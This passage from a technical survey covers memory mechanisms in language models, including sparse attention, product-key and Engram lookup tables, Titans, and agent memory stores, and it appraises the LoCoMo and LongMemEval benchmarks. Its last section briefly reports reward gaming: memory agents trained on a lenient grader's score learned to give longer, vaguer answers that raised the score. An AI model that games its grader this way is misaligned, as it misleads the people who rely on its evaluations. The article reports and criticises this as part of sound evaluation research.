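The differences go in both directions, so these results suggest that the two designs are roughly equal rather than that either is better. After further training on long texts, the model that had switched scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 72.0 for full attention. It scored slightly lower on variable tracking (96.8 against 97.8), in which a model has to follow a chain of assignments, such as x = 5, y = x, z = y, scattered through a long text. It also scored lower on tests that involve ranking or using retrieved documents (32.5 against 34.6), and Lai and colleagues say that a gap in long-context retrieval remains.

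With a million tokens in the context, the sparse model processed its input 14.2 times faster and generated text 7.6 times faster. Attention computation fell by a calculated factor of 28.4, but the search itself and less regular memory access offset part of that saving.

### Models released in 2026

Several open-weight models released in 2026 select parts of their context in this way. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 use DeepSeek's token selection. MiniMax uses its own method in MiniMax-M3, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a selection method for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

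| Model | What the search ranks | What attention reads |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 series | Single tokens | The best tokens |
| MiniMax-M3 | Blocks of 128 tokens | All tokens in 16 blocks |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Small blocks | All tokens in the selected blocks |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Compressed entries | The best entries and a local window |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Compressed entries, then a shortlist of them | 512 entries and a local window |

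In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, only one layer in four works like this. According to *Millie 2* (2026), the other three store earlier context in a fixed-size state, so the model combines a memory that grows with the context and one that stays the same size, as Jelassi and colleagues had recommended.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds compression before selection. Some layers merge every few tokens into one entry and select among the entries, while others compress much more heavily and read all the resulting entries. With a million tokens in the context, the larger V4 model uses 27 per cent as much computation per new token as DeepSeek-V3.2 and 10 per cent as much cache. Compression reduces storage, which Native Sparse Attention does not, but the model can no longer read the original tokens outside its local window. This makes it closer to Memo, which keeps only summaries, than to HCAM.

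*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) again searches in two stages. The first layer in the upper half of the model's 40 layers scores every entry, groups the entries into blocks and ranks the blocks by their highest-scoring entry. If it keeps 2,048 blocks of 8, the shortlist has 16,384 entries. Later layers that run their own search choose 512 entries from this shortlist. With this and other changes, the computation for each new token rises by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

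A shared shortlist could cause errors on questions that need several hops, much as the word index could in the Key-Value Memory Network, because later layers can't recover an entry that the first one left out. This risk is reduced because the shortlist is much larger than the final selection, the lower half of the network searches without it, and the model makes a new shortlist for every token it generates. *Multi-layer Indexer* also finds that neighbouring layers in models with DeepSeek's token selection choose strongly overlapping sets of tokens. But high average overlap is only weak evidence that the shortlist will include the rare token that only a later layer needs.

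Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, catalogued 59 releases up to September 2026 and found that attention designs were becoming more varied. They warn against crediting a model's quality to its attention method, since models also differ in size, training and the amount of reasoning they do. Their catalogue relies on public documentation, so it can't show how common these methods are in closed models.

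### A million slots from 2,000 half-keys

A language model can also look up information in a table that is part of its weights. The table gives the model more room for general knowledge, while each token uses only a few slots.

In a memory with a million slots, an ordinary search would compare every query with a million keys. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* avoids this by building each key from two halves. With 1,000 possible first halves and 1,000 possible second halves, there are 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 combinations, and each is the key of one slot.

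To find the best 32 slots, the layer splits the query in two and scores each half against its own set of 1,000 half-keys. A slot's score is the sum of its two half-key scores. The layer keeps the 32 best half-keys from each set, computes the scores of all 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, and takes the 32 highest. This gives the same result as a full search. A slot whose first half-key ranks 33rd can't be among the best 32, because 32 other slots have the same second half-key and a better first one. The search takes 2,000 half-length comparisons and about 1,000 additions.

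Each slot has its own value but shares its half-keys with other slots, so training can't adjust one slot's key without changing 999 others. This doesn't seem to do much harm. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* reports that in a language model with about 147,000 slots, ordinary keys left 90 per cent of the slots unused, while product keys left less than 1 per cent unused and lowered perplexity from 22.1 to 20.7. With a million slots, perplexity fell to 18.0.

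*Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) uses the same lookup for larger tables. The alternative, an approximate index like the one in the Sparse Access Memory, would need constant rebuilding because the keys keep changing during training.

Developers can also use such a table to add facts after training. In sparse memory fine-tuning, they freeze the rest of the network and train only the slots that the new fact uses. This should cause less forgetting than changing weights that every input uses. The benefit disappears if the new fact shares its slots with much of what the model already knows, so developers need to choose slots that the model rarely reads for other text.

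### Engram: looking up phrases

DeepSeek's Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, finds its slots without comparing keys at all. It works out the address from the last few tokens:

1. Engram merges variants of a token, such as "Apple" and "apple", and takes the last two and the last three tokens of the text so far.
2. Eight hash functions, which are fixed formulas that turn a phrase into a row number, pick eight rows for each of the two phrases. Unrelated phrases sometimes land on the same row, but they are unlikely to do so under all eight formulas.
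3. Engram joins the rows into one vector e, and two learned matrices turn it into a key k and a value v.
4. The model's current vector h acts as the query. After rescaling h and k, Engram computes a gate and adds the gated value to the network, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

   α = σ(h · k / √d), output = α v

The key therefore controls how much of the retrieved value is used and plays no part in finding the slot. The gate can close if the rows' contents don't fit the context. In a trained model, gates opened at the ends of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

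Because the addresses depend only on the text, a computer can fetch the rows before the layer uses them. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics chip, which slowed text generation by less than 3 per cent.

The main comparison was between a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, and a version that replaced 17 of its 72 selectable experts with an Engram table. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

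| Test | Experts only | With Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| C-Eval, Chinese exam questions | 58.0 | 62.7 | 4.7 |
| TriviaQA, general facts | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| PopQA, facts about people and things | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| BBH, mixed reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| MATH, competition problems | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
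| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 71.8 | 72.7 | 0.9 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 3.4 on MMLU, but that figure is for MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test. Cheng and colleagues emphasize that reasoning improved more than knowledge, which is true of the examples they chose but not consistently true across the full results. Scores on C-Eval, a knowledge test, rose almost as much as scores on BBH, a reasoning test, and scores on some other reasoning tests barely changed.

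The Engram paper attributes the reasoning gains to the work that Engram saves. Earlier research found that a language model needed about six layers to work out the meaning of "Diana, Princess of Wales", starting from Wales the country. If a lookup supplies the meaning early, later layers are free for other work, as if the network were deeper. Two measurements fit this explanation. With Engram, the model's intermediate vectors pointed to its final prediction at earlier layers, and its vectors at layer 5 were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without Engram. These results show that processing finished earlier, but not that the spare layers caused the better reasoning.

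Cheng and colleagues also switched the table off in a trained model. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29 and 44 per cent of their former level, while reading comprehension kept 81 to 93 per cent. The model evidently depended on the table for facts. But the drop doesn't measure how many more facts the model knew because of the table, since the model trained without Engram stored most of the same facts elsewhere and scored only 1.9 points lower on TriviaQA. Part of the drop may also come from running the network without the table, which never happened in training.

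A table can't replace computation. At a fixed total size, the model performed best when the table held 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that are idle for any given token, and it performed worse when the table held much more.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 196 billion parameters in its Engram table and 552 billion in the rest of the model. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar table with 51 billion parameters. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) notes that DeepSeek dropped a small mixing step from the original design, while Qwen's developers kept it. *NGM* (2026) builds phrase vectors from a model's existing word vectors, without any training.

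### Does the memory do the reasoning?

Engram also improved results on long texts. Cheng and colleagues compared the two models at points in training where they predicted text equally well, then gave both the same extra training on long inputs. The model with Engram scored 97.0 on a task that requires retrieving several planted facts at once, compared with 84.2 for the model without it. On variable tracking, the scores were 87.2 and 77.0.

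The second result shows that a memory can raise the score on a multi-step task without carrying out any of the steps. Engram can't follow the chain of assignments, because its table doesn't change after training and each lookup depends on at most three neighbouring tokens. The rest of the network has to connect the assignments. Cheng and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the table handles local phrases and leaves attention free for distant ones.

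The same caution applies to block selection, although there the memory does hold the relevant facts. Native Sparse Attention may improve HotpotQA results because the model uses what it found in one passage to retrieve a second, or because it is a better language model overall, since its training loss was lower throughout. MiniMax's researchers measured how often their search chose the same blocks as the main attention would have chosen, but like HCAM's attention weights, this doesn't show which blocks the answer depended on.

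### Memory that learns while reading

*Titans* (2025) describes a third kind of memory, a small neural network whose weights change as the model reads. The main model turns each token into a key and a value, and a step of gradient descent trains the memory to produce the value from the key. The gradient and the resulting update are small when the memory already produces the right value and large when the text contradicts what it has stored, so the paper calls the gradient "surprise".

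When the memory is a single matrix, one such step on the squared error is the delta rule of Schlag and colleagues. Titans replaces the matrix with a deeper network and carries over some of the surprise from earlier tokens. It combines this memory with attention over a limited window and a set of learned vectors that stay the same for every text.

Titans can process contexts of more than 2 million tokens, but it does not necessarily remember them, because its memory has a fixed number of weights and is subject to the counting argument of Jelassi and colleagues.

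*ATLAS* (2025) updates the memory using a whole window of recent tokens instead of only the latest, because an event can be worth remembering even if none of its tokens is surprising by itself. The paper calls this memorization rather than learning, because usually nothing carries over to a new text once the memory is cleared.

The evidence for Titans is harder to check than the evidence for block selection. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, found the results difficult to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices open. It also included a variant without attention, to isolate what the memory contributes. Gated DeltaNet, a simpler relative of Titans, is already in wide use. It forms the fixed-size layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which keep a matrix memory and update it with a gated form of the delta rule.

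## Language-model agents with a store outside the network

Engram's table stays fixed after training, and Titans' memory usually starts empty with each new text. An assistant that must recall what a user said last month needs a store that lasts between conversations, and developers usually build it outside the network. The entries are mostly text. Their keys come from an embedding model, a separately trained network that turns text into a vector. Some agents also store programs. Liang and colleagues describe a skill library in which the key is a vector for a skill's description and the value is the code that performs the skill.

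In the Neural Turing Machine, an error in the answer could change how the network wrote to its memory and searched it. With a store outside the network, no gradient from the task reaches the store or the embedding model, so a failed search doesn't improve the next one. But developers can attach such a store to any language model without access to its weights, and people can read and correct the entries.

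### One cycle of writing and reading

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, tested a typical system, built on the open-source framework Mem0:

1. **Writing.** A small language model, GPT-5-nano, reads the conversation in segments of up to 8,000 characters and extracts short facts, such as "yoga twice a week".
2. **Indexing.** An embedding model turns each fact into a vector of 1,536 numbers. A database stores the vector with the text and builds an index for fast approximate search.
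3. **Retrieving.** The same embedding model turns the user's question into a vector, and the database returns the 20 facts with the highest cosine similarity to it.
4. **Inserting.** The system puts the text of those facts into the prompt along with the question, and GPT-5-mini writes the answer.

A conversation of about 100,000 tokens produced roughly 200 facts, and each question brought about 1,000 tokens of them into the prompt.

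A single search of this kind can miss one of the two facts needed to answer a question. Suppose a user once mentioned that Anna's brother works at the aquarium, and later that the aquarium is moving to Bristol. The question is "In which city will Anna's brother work?"

| Stored fact | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| Anna's brother works at the aquarium | 0.8 |
| Anna's brother grew up in Leeds | 0.7 |
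| Anna works in York | 0.6 |
| The aquarium is moving to Bristol | 0.3 |

If the search returns three facts, the model doesn't receive the one about Bristol and may answer Leeds or York. To find that fact, the system has to search again, this time for "aquarium", just as the end-to-end memory network needed a second hop to find the coin. Returning more facts from the first search also helps, until the store holds hundreds that mention Anna, her brother or a city.

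### What LoCoMo and LongMemEval contain

Researchers mostly compare these systems on two benchmarks. One is LoCoMo, which Maharana, Lee and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024). Language-model agents with invented personalities and life events wrote its dialogues, and people checked and edited them. The original set had 50 dialogues. According to *RecMem* (2026), the version now in common use has ten, averaging 16,000 tokens each, and 1,540 questions. The questions cover single facts, facts from several sessions, and dates, and some require outside knowledge. This version leaves out the questions with false premises.

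*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 questions about a user's chats with an assistant. The user mentions the evidence in passing, in up to six sessions scattered among many unrelated ones. For example, a user asking about car insurance reveals that they bought a car. Some questions test whether the assistant detects that a fact has changed or replies that it was never given the information. The standard version has about 115,000 tokens per question, and a longer one has about 1.5 million.

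Wu and colleagues also varied the keys and values. Storing each user message with its reply worked better than storing whole sessions, but reducing the entries to extracted facts lowered overall accuracy. The best arrangement kept the full text as the value and added the extracted facts to the key. This improved retrieval by 9.4 per cent and answers by 5.4 per cent, which supports the argument for separating keys from values.

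### H-MEM: from general to specific

*H-MEM* (Sun, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) arranges a store in four layers. After each exchange, a language model names a broad domain and a category, summarizes the keywords, and records the episode with a timestamp and a guess at the user's interests. Every entry in the upper three layers has a vector and pointers to the entries below it. A search picks the k domains that best match the query, then compares the query only with categories under those domains, and continues this way down to the episodes.

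With ten domains, 100 branches at each lower level and k = 10, this search takes about 3,000 comparisons instead of 10 million. Like any top-down search, it can miss everything beneath a misleading label.

In their preprint, Sun and Zeng (2025) tested H-MEM on the 50-dialogue version of LoCoMo with models of up to 7 billion parameters. With the largest model, the average F1 score was 39.4 for H-MEM, 31.6 for A-MEM (a store of linked notes) and 25.8 with the whole history in the prompt. On questions that require information from several sessions, H-MEM scored 38.7, compared with 10.2 with the whole history in the prompt. Models this small handle long prompts badly, so the results are weak evidence about stronger models.

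When the store was fullest, H-MEM took 80 milliseconds to search it, compared with 462 for a system that checked every entry. Sun and Zeng did not compare H-MEM with an approximate index like the one in Mem0, which also avoids checking every entry.

### Memora: several routes to one memory

*Memora* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows several routes to the same entry, whereas a strict tree gives each memory one place. Each entry has a short title, called its primary abstraction, and a value that holds the details. When new information arrives, the system looks for entries with similar titles, and a language model decides whether to merge the information into one of them or create a new entry. One entry can therefore hold all the changes to a project's schedule.

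Entries also have cue anchors, extra keys that each name a topic and an aspect of it. Several entries can share an anchor, so in the example above, an anchor about the aquarium could connect the brother's job with the move to Bristol. At each step of a search, a language model rewrites the query, adds entries linked to those it has found, or stops.

With GPT-4.1-mini, Memora scored 86.3 per cent on LoCoMo, compared with 82.5 per cent for the same model given the whole history. On LongMemEval, Memora scored 87.4 per cent and the model with the whole history scored 65.6, and Memora used about 2,900 tokens per question instead of 115,000. Memora did worse on questions about what the assistant had said, scoring 78.6 per cent against 98.2.

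The special structure made a modest difference in the ablations. Removing the anchors lowered the LoCoMo score to 85.1, as did storing raw conversation segments without the extracted facts. A single similarity search scored 84.9 and took 1.1 seconds per question, while the step-by-step search took 5.7 seconds. On questions that combine sessions, where following links should help most, the two searches scored 78.4 and 78.7.

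### The whole history, or plain retrieval from it

Memora's lead over supplying the whole history depends partly on which model reads the history. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit gave GPT-5-mini either the full conversation or the facts that Mem0 had retrieved, and it scored more than 30 points higher with the full conversation on both benchmarks. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a third option in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* They cut the raw history into 256-token pieces, retrieved the 128 most similar to the question, and used a second trained model to choose the best 15.

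| What the model received | Model | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from Mem0 | GPT-5-mini | 57.7 | 49.0 | Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit |
| Whole history | GPT-5-mini | 92.9 | 82.4 | Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit |
| Whole history | GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7 | 48.2 | Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit |
| Whole history | GPT-4.1-mini | 82.5 | 65.6 | Xia and colleagues |
| Entries from Memora | GPT-4.1-mini | 86.3 | 87.4 | Xia and colleagues |
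| Pieces of raw history | GPT-4.1-mini | 93.7 | 87.5 | Bao and colleagues |

The studies used different graders, so small differences between their results mean little. Within the first study, extraction clearly lost information. One user went from two yoga classes a week to three, and the store still listed two. Another asked how many days had passed between two museum visits, but the store had kept only the user's interest in art.

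For a 100,000-token conversation, Mem0 became cheaper than reading the whole history after about ten questions. Building its store cost about 4 cents, and each question cost 0.13 cents. Reading the whole history cost 2.7 cents the first time and about 0.4 cents each time afterwards, because of a discount for repeated text.

Plain retrieval also avoids most of the work of writing to memory. For a conversation of nearly a million tokens, Bao and colleagues built their store in 20 minutes, while Memora took 27 hours. Xia and colleagues had also tested plain retrieval with GPT-4.1-mini, and it scored only 63.3 on LoCoMo. They retrieved three 500-token pieces and did not use a second model to rank them, a weak baseline that can make an elaborate memory look necessary.

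Retrieval still fails on some chains of facts. Bao and colleagues used MEME, a benchmark of changing information. It includes "cascades", in which a change to one fact alters another through a rule stated earlier.

| Cascade questions answered correctly | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Best other memory system | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| Whole history | 3.7% | 48.2% |
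| Only the evidence available at that point | 1.8% | 82.3% |

GPT-4o-mini could not work out the consequences even when given the evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually could, so its low scores with the memory systems come mainly from what those systems retrieved. On questions about cascades and facts that change over time, plain retrieval found the value needed for the answer 91 per cent of the time, but the complete chain of facts leading to it only 56 per cent of the time. As models get better at reasoning, failure to retrieve the whole chain therefore accounts for a larger share of the remaining errors.

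### Learning what to write and retrieve

The systems described so far manage their memory by following instructions written by their designers. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a shift towards training agents to do this by reinforcement learning. In *Mem-α* (2025), for example, an agent learns to insert, update and delete entries, and its reward depends on how well a separate process later answers questions using those entries.

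*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains two models. A memory manager receives each new fact with related entries and chooses whether to add, update or delete an entry, or do nothing. An answering model receives 60 retrieved entries, picks out the useful ones and replies. In one conversation, Andrew adopts a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. An untrained manager treated this as a contradiction and deleted Buddy, while the trained manager updated the entry to include both dogs.

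The manager's reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, so nobody has to label the right memory operation. In the more successful version, the training program samples a group of attempts at the same decision and compares each reward r with the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets A = 1.73 and the other three get −0.58, so training makes the successful choice more likely. Yan and colleagues trained on 152 LoCoMo questions and tested on 1,307 others. The table shows the scores from a language-model grader.

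| Method | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen 2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, without training | 45.7 | 53.3 |
| Training to imitate GPT-5 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 62.7 | 61.5 |

Training by imitation also produces most of the gain over Mem0, and with Qwen, reinforcement learning adds almost nothing. With Llama, replacing the trained answering model with an untrained one lowered the score to 47.8, which suggests that better use of the retrieved entries mattered more than better writing to the store. *DeltaMem* (2026) notes that Memory-R1's models were trained directly on LoCoMo, an advantage that untrained baselines lack.

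Researchers have not settled how much updating and deleting stored entries helps. When Bao and colleagues made Mem0 add every update as a new entry and ignore deletions, its LoCoMo score rose from 67.4 to 69.4. In *AtomMem* (2026), removing the update operation from a trained agent lowered its performance considerably, while removing deletion had little effect. The tasks contained few conflicting facts, and both operations became more important when the store had limited space.

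### Do these agents learn their keys?

Memory-R1 learns what to write and what to ignore, but similarity search still chooses its 60 candidates. If the Bristol entry is not among them, the answering model cannot select it. The agent in *Learning to Retrieve* (2026) has the same limit, because its trained selector chooses only from what a similarity search finds. *MemRetriever* (2026) trains a model to search in several rounds, so it can learn to search for the aquarium next. This restores the learned query and the second hop, though the keys still come from an off-the-shelf embedding model. The gain from such training can be small. Xia and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to direct Memora's search, and the score rose from 83.6 to 84.1.

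Other researchers train the embeddings. *HiNS* (2026) improved retrieval on LoCoMo by training an embedding model on conversations, but did not measure whether the answers improved. *Agentic-R* (2026) alternates between training a search agent and its retriever, which learns from the agent's searches, but uses Wikipedia rather than an agent's own memories.

The closest approach to learned addressing is *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026). During training, it replaces the embedding h of a query or document with a random nearby direction e, drawn with probability

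π(e) ∝ exp(κ h · e)

A larger κ keeps e closer to h. If the shift from h to e improves retrieval or the answer, training moves the embedding model in that direction. The reward can therefore shape both queries and keys without a gradient through the search. In a lasting store, however, old keys stop matching new queries once the embedding model changes, as de Masson d'Autume and colleagues found. The system then has to recompute every key or adapt only its queries.

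### How far to trust the scores

A language model grades most of these answers. The usual LoCoMo instructions, reproduced in *ERSkill* (2026), tell it to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic". For *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), penfieldlabs wrote vague wrong answers to all 1,540 questions, and the grader accepted 63 per cent of them. It rejected about 89 per cent of answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date.

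Graders do better on real answers from memory systems. In *EvalMem* (2026), the grader's verdicts matched people's 96.7 per cent of the time, and switching to a different grader did not change the ranking of seven systems. *A-TMA* (2026) found 93 per cent agreement overall on whether answers were acceptable, but only 72 per cent on LoCoMo when graders could also award partial credit. Large gaps between systems are therefore probably real, though a system that gives vague answers may score too well. Systems trained on a grader's score can learn to exploit this leniency. When Yan and colleagues used the score as the reward, it rose from 57.5 to 63.6, but word overlap with the reference answers fell from 41.1 to 33.7 because the answers became longer.

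LoCoMo's reference answers contain errors too. penfieldlabs counted 99, or 6.4 per cent, and expert annotators for *LazyMem* (2026) found 19 among 314 questions, or 6.1 per cent. By the first count, a perfect system should score at most about 93.6, yet Bao and colleagues' plain retrieval scored 93.7. The grader accepted either some wrong answers or some correct answers that contradicted faulty references. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) gives an example of the second, where a grader with access to the dialogue accepted the right day although the reference named another. Either way, LoCoMo can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

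The standard version of LongMemEval has 115,000 tokens, which fit in a current model's context window, so a system can pass without a lasting memory. The longer version would be a better test, but most published comparisons use the standard one.

Much less evidence comes from products in use. Wu and colleagues tested two commercial assistants by hand on histories shorter than the benchmark's. ChatGPT with GPT-4o answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly, while GPT-4o scored 92 per cent when it read the same conversations directly. Those products have since changed. Most later studies ask questions only after loading a finished conversation, but a working assistant has to update its store between questions, and its mistakes can affect what the user says next.
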